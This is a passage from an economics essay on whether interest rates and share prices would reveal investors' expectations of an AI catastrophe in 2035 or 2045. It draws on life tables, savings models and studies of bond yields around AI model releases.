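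Combining these figures with the life table requires a typical age for each group. The table uses the middle age of each of the two central groups, 77 for the oldest group, and 35 for the youngest, because its older members hold most of its wealth.

| Age group | Share of all wealth | Share of shares and funds | Typical age | Alive in 2035 | Alive in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 6.6% | 6% | 35 | 98.1% | 94.7% |
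| 40–54 | 19.8% | 14% | 47 | 96.2% | 87.7% |
| 55–69 | 41.7% | 41% | 62 | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| 70 and over | 32.0% | 39% | 77 | 61.0% | 11.8% |

Multiplying each group's share of all wealth by its chance of being alive in 2045, and adding up the results, gives

6.2 + 17.3 + 27.0 + 3.8 = 54%

The same sum gives 82% for 2035. For shares and funds alone, the figures are 79% for 2035 and 49% for 2045. So the owners of about four fifths of American household wealth can expect to live to 2035, and the owners of about half of it to 2045.

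The typical age of the oldest group is the weakest assumption. If it were 74 instead of 77, the figure for all wealth in 2045 would be 57%, and at 80 it would be 52%. The calculation also leaves out foreign investors, who own many American shares.

The owners of wealth used to be younger. In 1990, households under 40 had 11.8% of wealth and those aged 70 or over had 19.2%, according to SmartAsset's *Wealth Distribution in the U.S. By Generation*. If wealth were still divided that way, the owners of 65% of it, rather than 54%, could expect to be alive 19 years later at 2024 death rates. The gap between older and younger households may have widened since the latest estimates. IBTimes UK's *Americans Over 75 Pull Further Ahead in the Wealth Race* reports that in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, published in October 2026, the median wealth of households headed by someone aged 75 or over had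 risen by 37% after inflation in three years, while that of households under 35 had fallen by 23%.

### A date inside a saver's lifetime

People who expect extinction within their lifetimes have less reason to save, as Chow and colleagues argue. Suppose three people aged 60, 70 and 80 each have £300,000, earn no interest and plan to spend the money evenly until they are 95. At the end of 2026, they learn for certain when the world will end.

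| Age | Yearly spending as planned | If the world ends at the end of 2045 | If it ends at the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | £8,600 | £15,800 | £33,300 |
| 70 | £12,000 | £15,800 | £33,300 |
| 80 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £33,300 |

The 80-year-old ignores a catastrophe dated 2045 because she planned to have spent everything by 2041. The other two have to sell assets faster. If only a few people did this, others would buy at nearly the same price. If most people did, prices would fall for lack of buyers until the return on assets was high enough to persuade someone to hold them.

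In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) describe the long-run interest rate as settling where the value of existing assets equals the amount that households and foreigners want to hold. Anything that makes people want to hold less wealth pushes the rate up.

A small chance of catastrophe has a much smaller effect than a catastrophe that is certain to happen on a known date. In the cut-off village with an everlasting orchard and no other way to save, the young spend 50 of their 100 sacks on the orchard. If each generation has a 10% chance of dying before old age, they spend only 47.4 sacks, so the orchard's price falls by about 5% and the return for those who survive rises from 20% to 21.1%.

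Other forces can easily hide a change of this size. Auclert and colleagues project that the ageing of the American population will increase the wealth people want to hold by 200% of national income between 2024 and 2100, which would lower interest rates if nothing else changed. Government borrowing to pay for pensions and health care would raise them. Real rates could therefore stay low even if savers had some fear of extinction.

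The behaviour of young savers is also hard to interpret. Americans in Generation Z contributed 65% more to individual retirement accounts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the fund company Fidelity cited by the blog A Wealth of Common Sense. Most of these savers will not retire until the 2060s, so few of them can be certain that the world will end by 2045. But many may think there is a 10% chance of it. In the village example, that would reduce their saving by about 5%, which is too small to notice next to a rise of 65%. The blog suggests that some of the rise comes from people who cannot afford a home and so have more money left to invest.

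### A date beyond it

If an owner expects to die before a catastrophe, it matters to him only through its effects on resale value and his heirs. A man of 75 with no heirs, for example, might own shares worth £300,000 and plan to sell a tenth of them each year, living on the proceeds until 2036. If younger buyers come to fear a catastrophe in 2045 and pay 5% less throughout, he will receive £28,500 a year instead of £30,000.

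A saver who already plans to sell everything before 2045 gains little from learning before anyone else that the world will certainly end that year. He would do better to sell faster only if he thought buyers were about to become worried. If they never do, he can still spend as much as he planned.

The man's last buyer will probably be alive in 2045, since someone who is 45 in 2036 has a 97% chance of living another nine years. Even an old owner without heirs can be one sale away from someone with a personal stake in what happens that year.

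A woman of 75 with a daughter of 45 has more reason to act. She can expect to live another 13.2 years, so her daughter would inherit in about 2039 and have six years to spend the money before 2045. If the mother gives it to her now, the daughter has 19 years. A mother who expects the catastrophe in 2045 and cares about her daughter should therefore hand over money sooner, or spend more of it herself, even though she will probably be dead by then. Either way, the family sells assets earlier than it had planned.

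### How much retirees leave behind

Households headed by someone aged 75 or over have the highest median wealth of any age group, about $504,000 in 2025, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Their average wealth was 5% above the national average in 1983 and 55% above it in 2022, according to NBER's *Shifting Wealth of US Age Groups*, which summarises work by the economist Edward Wolff. Retired people therefore do not seem to spend their savings quickly, so their heirs could matter to the market.

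These figures do not prove that individual retirees save. The survey covers different families each time, as IBTimes UK points out, so it cannot separate how a family's wealth changes with age from differences between generations. Rich people also tend to live longer, and rising share prices can increase a family's wealth even if it sells some shares every year.

Many retirees will probably still leave a lot behind. Suppose an 80-year-old has the median wealth of about $504,000 and spends 4% of it each year. After nine years, in 2035, she will have about $323,000 left, even if her investments earn nothing. She has a 50% chance of dying before then. To spend everything by 2035, she would have to spend $56,000 a year on top of her other income, and much of her wealth may be the home she lives in.

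People can leave money behind without meaning to. A person who lives alone and has no relatives may keep $300,000 in case she reaches 100 or needs years of nursing, and then die at 84. She cares about a distant catastrophe only to the extent that she might live to see it, or might have to sell when prices have fallen. A mother who keeps the same sum for her daughter also cares about what happens during her daughter's lifetime. Their accounts look the same, so an economist can't tell from wealth data which of them owns a particular share.

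The Economist's *Seniors now own record share of US stocks* reports that some older people may be buying shares that their children and grandchildren will keep for decades, while others may have to sell in a long slump to pay for care. A financial planner described a client in her late 90s, with about $20 million, who bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia while in a hospice. Her own future spending cannot explain the purchase, but she may have been thinking of her heirs, or may simply have enjoyed investing.

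### Annuities

Retirees can avoid leaving money behind by accident if they buy an *annuity*, a contract in which an insurer takes a lump sum and pays an income for as long as the buyer lives. An 80-year-old American lives for another 9.4 years on average, so if interest rates were zero and the insurer had no costs, £100,000 would buy her about £10,600 a year for life. The money left by those who die early goes to those who live longer. About 4.6% of 80-year-olds die within a year, so the survivors' share of the pool grows by about 4.8% that year, on top of any interest. At 90, this extra growth is about 16%.

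Someone who has put all her savings into an annuity with fixed payments has nothing left to sell or bequeath, so a catastrophe expected after her death cannot affect her even through the resale value of assets. The insurer holds the assets instead, but it needs them only until its last customer dies.

People with a guaranteed income for life also need less wealth. Auclert and colleagues found that since 1950 the expansion of Social Security, the American state pension, had reduced the amount of wealth people wanted to hold, although other forces outweighed this effect. They calculate that if the government cut benefits, people would save more and interest rates would fall.

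Annuities cannot insure anyone against extinction. The insurer can pay a woman of 95 because other customers died at 82, but if all the customers die on the same day, nobody is left to receive the money in the pool.

### Why descendants do not help

Having descendants resembles an annuity in this respect. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a person's own risk of death with the risk of human extinction. It assumes that each year a person has the same chance *m* of dying at every age, that humanity has a chance *M* of dying out, and that people have no other reason to prefer consuming now to consuming later.

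A person who cares only about herself multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), because she will enjoy it only if she and humanity both survive. She has no reason to distinguish between the two dangers. A person who cares equally about every member of her family line also allows for births. If *b* is the birth rate, she multiplies by

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

In a family of constant size, births replace deaths, so (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only the factor 1 − M remains. A saver's risk of dying no longer makes her value the future less, because someone else in the family will enjoy what she leaves, but the risk of extinction still does because no one would be left to enjoy it.

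Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary case in which births only partly replace deaths, because a child carries only about half of each parent's genes. The factor is then (1 − M)(1 − m)¹⁻ᵅ, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well a birth makes up for a death.

The table gives the value in 2026 of a unit of satisfaction in 2045, calculated from their formulas with a yearly death risk of 2% and α at one half.

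| Whom the person cares about | No risk of extinction | 1% yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Only herself | 68% | 56% |
| Her genes | 83% | 68% |
| Her whole family line, at constant size | 100% | 83% |

In each row, the risk of extinction lowers the value by the same 17%. Caring about descendants makes a person more patient but does not reduce this effect. The patience of the person in the last row changes if she learns that humanity may die out, but not if a doctor tells her that she has a fatal illness. A parent can therefore care about a date well beyond her own death, and may react to it more strongly than to news about herself.

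From this, Growiec and Prettner derive the paradox in their title. People who accept that extinction is likely become more impatient, so they are less willing to pay now for measures that would make it less likely. The exception is when they believe a particular measure would work, because they would then expect the risk to fall.

If people know the exact date of extinction, the yearly factor in the model contains only *m*, however near the date is, because the factor only compares one year with another before the end. A known date made people spend much faster in the example of the £300,000 because it removed all the years after it. A person of 60 in that example still values 2030 and 2040 equally, but she spends more in both because she no longer needs money for 2050. An uncertain date instead lowers the value of every later year a little.

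The comparison with descendants simplifies real life. The model assumes a family line large enough that it will not die out by chance, but the line of a mother with one child could. The death rate also rises steeply with age, so extinction risk lowers young people's chances of survival the most. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1%, a 40-year-old's chance of being alive in 2045 would fall from 93% to 77%, while an 80-year-old's would fall from 5% to 4%.

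### What people believe about their own survival

As Growiec and Prettner emphasise, savers act on the risks they believe in, not the true ones. Their model leaves open how strongly saving responds to these beliefs. Suppose someone with log utility divides 100 sacks of grain between youth and old age, and thinks her chance of reaching old age is p. She will save 100p / (1 + p) sacks.

| Chance she gives herself of reaching old age | Sacks saved |
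|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 90% | 47 |
| 70% | 41 |
| 40% | 29 |

Surveys that ask people to estimate their own chances of survival generally find that younger adults underestimate them and the very old overestimate them. If they act on these beliefs, the young will save too little and the old will spend too slowly, which fits the large sums many old people still hold. A 77-year-old investor told The Economist that he had enough money for the rest of his life unless he lived unusually long, so he could afford to take risks. He kept only about 8% of his portfolio in cash.

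Evidence on how saving responds to people's own life expectancy may understate how it would respond to expected extinction. Someone who expects to die at 70 may keep saving for her children, which weakens the link between life expectancy and saving. If she expected her children to die too, she would no longer have that reason to save.

People may also discount the future so heavily that a small yearly risk of extinction hardly changes their plans. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with about 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, £100 in 2045 is worth about 40p in 2026.

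### Which horizon binds

The owners of about 80% of wealth and shares can expect to be alive in 2035, so lifespan is not the main obstacle to pricing a catastrophe that year. Most of them have their own reason to save less if they believe in the danger. Prices may still not respond, because many of these people leave their money with managers whose employers judge them over about three years.

Lifetimes matter much more for a catastrophe dated 2045, because people over 66 are more likely than not to die before then. If the shares owned by people aged 55 to 69 are spread evenly across those ages, people over 66 hold about 47% of households' shares. They have to rely on heirs or resale value, but most of them will sell or leave their shares directly to someone young enough to live to 2045.

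Professional trading could put more owners between today and 2045. In the simplified example of the fund manager with news of a contract, the news lost a fifth of its value with each sale. One sale from a retiree to a younger person would leave 80% of the value, while six sales between managers who each hold for three years would leave 26%. For 2035, three such sales would leave 51%. The example concerns good news about a company that survives, so the number of sales carries over to extinction but the percentages do not. For both dates, that number depends more on how long managers hold their shares than on how long their clients live.

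## Bonds and shares in 2026 and an AI catastrophe in the 2030s or 2040s

On 3 December 2026, investors could earn a yearly return, or *yield*, of 5.056% by lending to the American government for ten years and 5.403% by lending for 30, according to More (2026), in *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*. The ten-year bond will repay its buyer in 2036, after a hypothetical AI catastrophe in 2035 but before one in 2045. The 30-year bond will repay in 2056, after both. If many lenders feared such a catastrophe, they might ask for more interest, which would raise yields.

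### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates can help to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They first posted the argument in January 2023 and were still revising it in June 2026. They start from the Ramsey rule, a formula for a family that lives for ever and foresees everything:

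r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much less the family values next year than this year, g is the growth rate of its consumption, and σ is how readily it moves consumption between years when interest rates change. With ρ and g at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises ρ, and therefore the rate, by about one point, because the family may not be there to enjoy next year.

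Short-lived people give a similar result. In the overlapping generations model that Chow and colleagues use, each person lives for two periods, has log utility and saves by financing machinery and other capital. The formula becomes

r = ρ + g + γ

where γ depends on population growth and on the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Nobody in this model leaves anything to children. Extinction still raises the rate if it may come before the young grow old, because they save less.

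The formula adds the whole danger to the interest rate, but the increase is smaller in a worked example. In the cut-off village, young people with a 10% chance of dying before old age saved 47.4 sacks instead of 50. Suppose they put their savings into machinery that wears out within a generation. Because they save less, machinery is scarcer and earns more, and in the long run a saver who survives gets back 5.6% more than she would without the danger. She would need 11.1% more to be fully compensated. Spread over 30 years, the danger adds about 0.2 points a year to the interest rate, instead of the 0.35 the formula gives. Savers accept partial compensation because they will need something to live on if they survive.

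Chow and colleagues also note that an approaching extinction does not affect interest rates if everyone in the economy is short-sighted. But they argue that rates will rise if people working in financial markets can foresee it, even if ordinary consumers cannot. A trader who expects long-term rates to rise can sell long-term bonds now, which lowers their price and raises their yield. This step assumes the trader can profit from being right.

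In theory, the claim that extinction risk raises interest rates is more robust than the claim that fast growth does. Extinction risk raises rates in every model that Chow and colleagues examine. Fast growth need not raise them if people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, or if new products keep extra money as useful as ever. But the evidence is stronger for growth. In their own tests, using forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth raises real rates. For the effect of a higher risk of death on saving, they rely on other people's studies.

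### How large the signal would be in bond yields

Suppose a bond makes a single payment after n years, and the payment will be worthless if a catastrophe comes first. Lenders who want the same average return as before need a yield y such that

p × (1 + y)ⁿ = (1 + r)ⁿ

where p is the chance that no catastrophe comes before the payment and r is the yield without the danger. The table shows how many percentage points the danger adds to the yield when r is 2%.

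| Chance of a catastrophe before repayment | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe at 10%. If lenders saw a 10% chance of such a catastrophe before 2046, they would ask for about half a percentage point more yield on a 20-year bond. Ordinary news often moves yields by that much within a few months.

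The date of the catastrophe matters because a bond that matures before it does not need a higher yield. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, David Beckworth asked Halperin whether the eventual death of the universe should raise interest rates. Halperin replied that it should, but only for loans that last until then.

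An observer could therefore look for the danger by comparing bonds of different lengths. At the yields of 3 December, $100 would grow over 30 years to $485 at the 30-year rate, but to only $439 at the ten-year rate. If the extra $46 compensated lenders only for the risk of a catastrophe between 2036 and 2056, it would imply a chance of about 9%. But lenders usually want a higher yield on longer loans anyway, because inflation or interest rates may change. Nobody can tell from the two yields how much of the gap, if any, comes from fear of a catastrophe.

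### What shares would lose

Halperin pointed out that shares are harder to interpret than bonds, because extinction would lower their prices while faster growth might raise them. The size of the fall depends on the proportion of a share's value that comes from payments after the date of the catastrophe. The formula in the orchard section gives this proportion. In most recent years, American companies have paid dividends of 1% to 2% of their share price, and share buybacks bring the total returned to shareholders to perhaps 3%. The table assumes that investors require a return of 7% a year and counts from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035 or 2045.

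| Yearly payout as a share of the price | Value beyond 2035 | Value beyond 2045 | Fall in price from a 10% chance in 2035 | Fall in price from a 10% chance in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| 2% | 84% | 70% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| 3% | 77% | 58% | 7.7% | 5.8% |

Moving the catastrophe ten years further away makes little difference, because most of the dividends come even later. Halperin roughly estimates that the average payment on shares is 10 or 20 years away, much sooner than these payouts imply. If the average is 20 years, only 38% of the value comes from payments after 2045, and a 10% chance of catastrophe then lowers the price by 3.8%.

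A fall of 4% to 9% would be hard to attribute to fear of a catastrophe. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5% in one week of October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026), and that fall could be explained without extinction risk. If the fear grew slowly over several years, it would lower prices by a percentage point or two a year, and rising profits could easily hide that.

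### A machine that pays one day too late

Graabak, a former McKinsey consultant, replied to Chow and colleagues with a thought experiment about a money machine. Its owner puts in a dollar, and the machine later pays out $100 plus interest for the wait. A patient investor would pay up to $99 for the machine today. Graabak then supposes that the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives, when everyone is either dead or so rich that $100 no longer matters.

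The person who owns the machine on the last day gets nothing from it. The owner before her could not sell it to anyone who understood this, so it is worth nothing to him either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner back to today. The machine is like the village notes after the mayor's announcement, except that here nobody needs to know the date, because the payment always comes too late. An investor who is sure transformative AI is coming therefore cannot profit by buying something that pays only after it arrives.

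A bet on rising interest rates, by contrast, can pay off before the catastrophe. Suppose a trader is certain that the world will end at the end of 2045. At the end of 2026 she borrows a bond that will pay $100 on that date and sells it for $60, a yield of 2.75%. She invests the $60 at the same yield, so she has $78 ten years later. If other investors by then believe there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe, the bond costs only $55. She buys one, returns it to the lender and keeps $23.

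If nobody else has become worried, the bond costs $78 and she makes nothing. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that others will agree with her by then, the bet is worth about $2.35 to her, which is less than it would cost to borrow the bond for ten years at 30 cents a year. So she does not trade, even though she is certain about the catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the same objection. A trader who foresees an ordinary event, such as a pandemic that most people survive, moves prices early because she expects to be paid when everyone can see that she was right. Nobody would be left to see it after extinction, so she could be paid only if most investors accepted her view years before the end. Yudkowsky thinks that this is very unlikely with AI, although it might happen with an asteroid. He concludes that we can infer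 from calm markets only that traders do not expect general alarm in the next few years, not whether people will be alive in 2045.

He added that foresight may not be enough to correct prices even when traders can collect the payout. Some traders foresaw the American housing crash of 2006–2008 and made large profits, but they did not have enough money to move the whole market in advance.

### Would the fear spread first?

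The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that people worried about AI should still be able to profit. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he suggests that they short some markets, or buy contracts that gain when prices swing widely, and use the profits to relieve suffering before the catastrophe. At a conference, many of them told him that this would not work because a deceptive AI would take everyone by surprise. Cowen replied that they were in effect predicting that no further evidence or argument would persuade any investor, and asked why anyone should hold a view that 20 more years of evidence will not make more convincing.

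This is a good reply to someone who expects the evidence to get steadily stronger, because that person should also expect other investors to notice it, and should bet on their noticing. But someone who believes in the danger may think the evidence will stay mixed until very late, or that investors will grow calmer with each year in which nothing happens, as the long-lived investors would in Klishchuk's model. She may also expect AI to become dangerous so quickly that only months pass between the first clear evidence and the catastrophe. Cowen's argument shows that she has to explain why the warning will come late or not at all, but not that an early warning must come.

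Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and economics, disagreed with Graabak on a different point. He knows many investors who expect transformative AI soon, but they bet on it by buying shares in AI companies because these have earned more than bets on interest rates. Investors in Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI had already made large profits. These shares can keep rising even if AI later kills their owners, as long as enough investors think that ownership will still matter. He added that these investors like cheap 30-year mortgages, which let them spend or invest now and repay much later.

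Graabak agreed. His machine pays nothing only if savings are useless in every future with powerful AI, an assumption he accepted from Chow and colleagues for the sake of argument. If investors think there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI companies will make enormous profits, they may want more AI shares when AI improves quickly. Nvidia's share price can therefore be high even when investors are very worried. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) called the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish" for investors.

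### Selling and spending

Someone who expects a catastrophe can also benefit without persuading anyone, by selling assets faster and spending the money, like the savers in the previous section. These sales can affect prices despite the missing payout, but whether the effect is large enough to detect depends on how much wealth such investors own.

American households had about $173 trillion of wealth in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve estimates used in the previous section. If the owners of 1% of it expected the world to end in 2045 and spent their wealth evenly until then, they would sell about $91 billion of assets a year. By comparison, GlobalCapital's *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe* cites a forecast from the research firm CreditSights that technology companies would spend $825 billion on new equipment, mainly data centres, in 2026. People who expected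 the world to end would have to own about a tenth of all household wealth before their sales matched that figure, and some of those sales would have happened anyway.

Graabak reached a similar conclusion. He estimated that tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save before interest rates moved noticeably, so he thought that interest rates reflected the views of the upper middle class in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors. This limits the argument that far-sighted traders are enough to price in an event. They would be enough if they survived to collect their winnings, but when the event is extinction, they can gain only by spending their own money beforehand or by guessing when the public will become alarmed.

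### What bond yields did when new AI models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates changed when AI news arrived, rather than what their level should be. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expected these models to bring either fast growth or extinction closer, the theory of Chow and colleagues implies that long-term yields should have risen.

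Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began two or three weeks before the release, possibly because outside experts had already tried some of the models. Yields on inflation-linked government bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation does not explain the whole fall.

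Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be chance by picking 30 random dates, with the same number in each year, and repeating this 5,000 times. If releases had no effect, falls as large as the real ones would occur about 4% of the time over the period from three weeks before a release to three weeks after it, and 13% of the time over the period from six weeks before to six weeks after. A second test with weaker assumptions gave 8% and 15%. The evidence for a fall is therefore fairly strong over the shorter period and weak over the longer one.

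They then separated the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell reliably only around the 17 releases that seemed to show faster progress. The result kept the same direction when they left out any three releases, though for some combinations it was no longer statistically significant. This check matters because one release, on 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which had also affected yields.

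One interpretation is that each release reassured investors. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average fall in yields corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases this adds up to 2.9 percentage points. Investors must then have put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more in late 2022, which is a 45% chance over 20 years. Bond investors are unlikely ever to have thought the chance was that high.

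They also found direct evidence that a change in the chance of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day are both worthless if everyone is dead by then, so a change in the chance of extinction changes both prices in the same proportion. But the ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to the inflation-linked ones, and this change was marginally significant for bonds with nine or more years to run. Investors seem to have changed their expectations about the world in which they survive, perhaps expecting lower inflation.

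The same model can explain the fall if investors lowered their growth expectations by about 0.05 points a year for each release, which would be an odd response to news of faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi have changed the emphasis of their conclusion. In 2025, Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of an earlier version under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and answered "No", because the falls seemed to show that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or of extinction. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, since news about AI moves the prices of government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

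### How AI could lower interest rates

Several economists have proposed reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. In Caleb Maresca's model (abstract quoted on Marginal Revolution), if AI automates most human work, the profits go mainly to people who own shares and other risky assets. People who live on wages and hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept a lower return. In Maresca's main calculation, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, and yields on bonds of every maturity fall slightly.

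Maresca found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In the model, the gains from AI will be shared out according to wealth, so households compete to build up wealth for a larger share of those gains as well as for the income it earns. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. The two models suggest that the direction of the effect depends on details of how the gains from AI are divided, which nobody knows yet.

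Another explanation is that the AI boom makes rich people richer, and since they save a larger share of their income than other people, they buy more safe bonds. A third is that faster growth would make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, so investors regard its bonds as safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against an American default did not follow the same pattern. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the bond manager PIMCO, also suggests that AI may lower real interest rates for some years by increasing demand for safe assets, even if it eventually raises growth.

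These explanations all concern growth and who benefits from it, so they do not contradict the claim that extinction risk raises interest rates. But investors who read about a powerful new model may come to expect more growth, more inequality and more danger at once. If the danger raises the 20-year yield by half a percentage point and demand for safe bonds lowers it by the same amount, the yield does not change, and an economist who looks only at the yield would conclude that investors had not reacted.

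### Bond investors hear about extinction

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that research on AI's risks could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, and President Trump dismissed the idea. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening, just wait* asked how bond investors should price a threat to the survival of humanity. It cited one AI researcher's estimate that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. It said that bond investors can easily price a ten-year risk, but advised them to worry first about inflation, recession and the cost of government borrowing.

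If that estimate is taken literally, a 10% chance over ten years should add about 1.1 points to the ten-year yield, as the table of yields shows. The yield rose by nearly as much, 0.99 points, in the year to 3 December 2026, according to the German market report *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), but most of that rise has more ordinary causes.

Oil prices are one influence on bond yields. Brent crude reached $108 a barrel in the same September week that the ten-year Treasury yield reached 5% for the first time since 2023. When Brent slipped below $95 on 3 December, yields fell too. Inflation was so high that traders were certain the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate by a quarter of a point on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). By August, 30-year yields in America, France, Japan and Britain were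 all near their highest since the financial crisis of 2007–09. Hindustan Times' *Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom* attributes this to inflation, large budget deficits, the Iran war and tariffs.

AI investment also raises yields, whether or not investors fear a catastrophe. The Hindustan Times article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would invest $1 trillion in data centres in 2026, which makes money scarcer for other borrowers. American companies with good credit ratings, led by the largest technology firms, had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds by October, 29% more than a year earlier. Halperin said in March that such borrowing was probably already pushing up interest rates, and gave the example of a $27 billion bond from Meta. This explanation for higher yields is particularly hard to separate from fear of a catastrophe, because faster progress in AI should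 increase both the borrowing and the fear.

An episode in October partly separates the two. Investors worried about slowing revenue growth at Anthropic and the falling price of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points to 5.10% on 15 October, even though two reports had shown higher inflation than expected. It fell by about 0.17 points over the week. If AI disappoints, companies will borrow less and the economy may weaken, and both would lower yields. The "scare" in Yardeni's title was about AI companies' profits, not extinction.

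Yields fell both when investors doubted the AI boom and when laboratories released models that showed faster progress, so they are not a simple gauge of what investors expect from AI.

### Which readings of the prices survive

The prices do not fit the idea that investors in general expect an AI catastrophe and are saving less because of it. Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within its historical range. If lenders wanted full compensation, a 50% chance of a catastrophe by 2056 would account for about 2.4 points of that. Without the danger, the rate would then have been only about 0.35%, even though governments and technology companies were borrowing enormous sums.

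A smaller chance is much harder to exclude, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without it.

| 30-year real rate without the danger | Chance of a catastrophe by 2056 that would bring it to 2.75% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 7% |
| 2.75% or more | 0% |

Economists cannot estimate to within half a percentage point what the yield would be without the danger, so the yield could reflect a 10% or even 20% chance of catastrophe without anyone being able to show it. If savers accept less than full compensation for the danger, as in the machinery example, an even larger chance could go undetected.

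In their original post, Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for low real rates: either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive. The argument about the missing payout adds a third, that the best-informed traders may think a catastrophe is likely and still leave prices alone because they see no way to be paid. In that case, low rates are evidence only that most savers are not preparing for one. This weakens the case for taking comfort from the markets more than the case for watching interest rates, since a large and lasting fall in saving would still raise them.

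Investors' finite lifetimes explain little of the calm in bond and share markets about a catastrophe in 2035, because most owners of wealth can expect to be alive then. Most of them probably do not expect a catastrophe, or think the chance is too small to change their plans.

For a catastrophe in 2045, expectations about the next buyer matter more. Even an investor who is certain it will happen can buy a 30-year bond in 2026 and sell it in 2036 without a loss, as long as the next buyer is not yet worried about the catastrophe.
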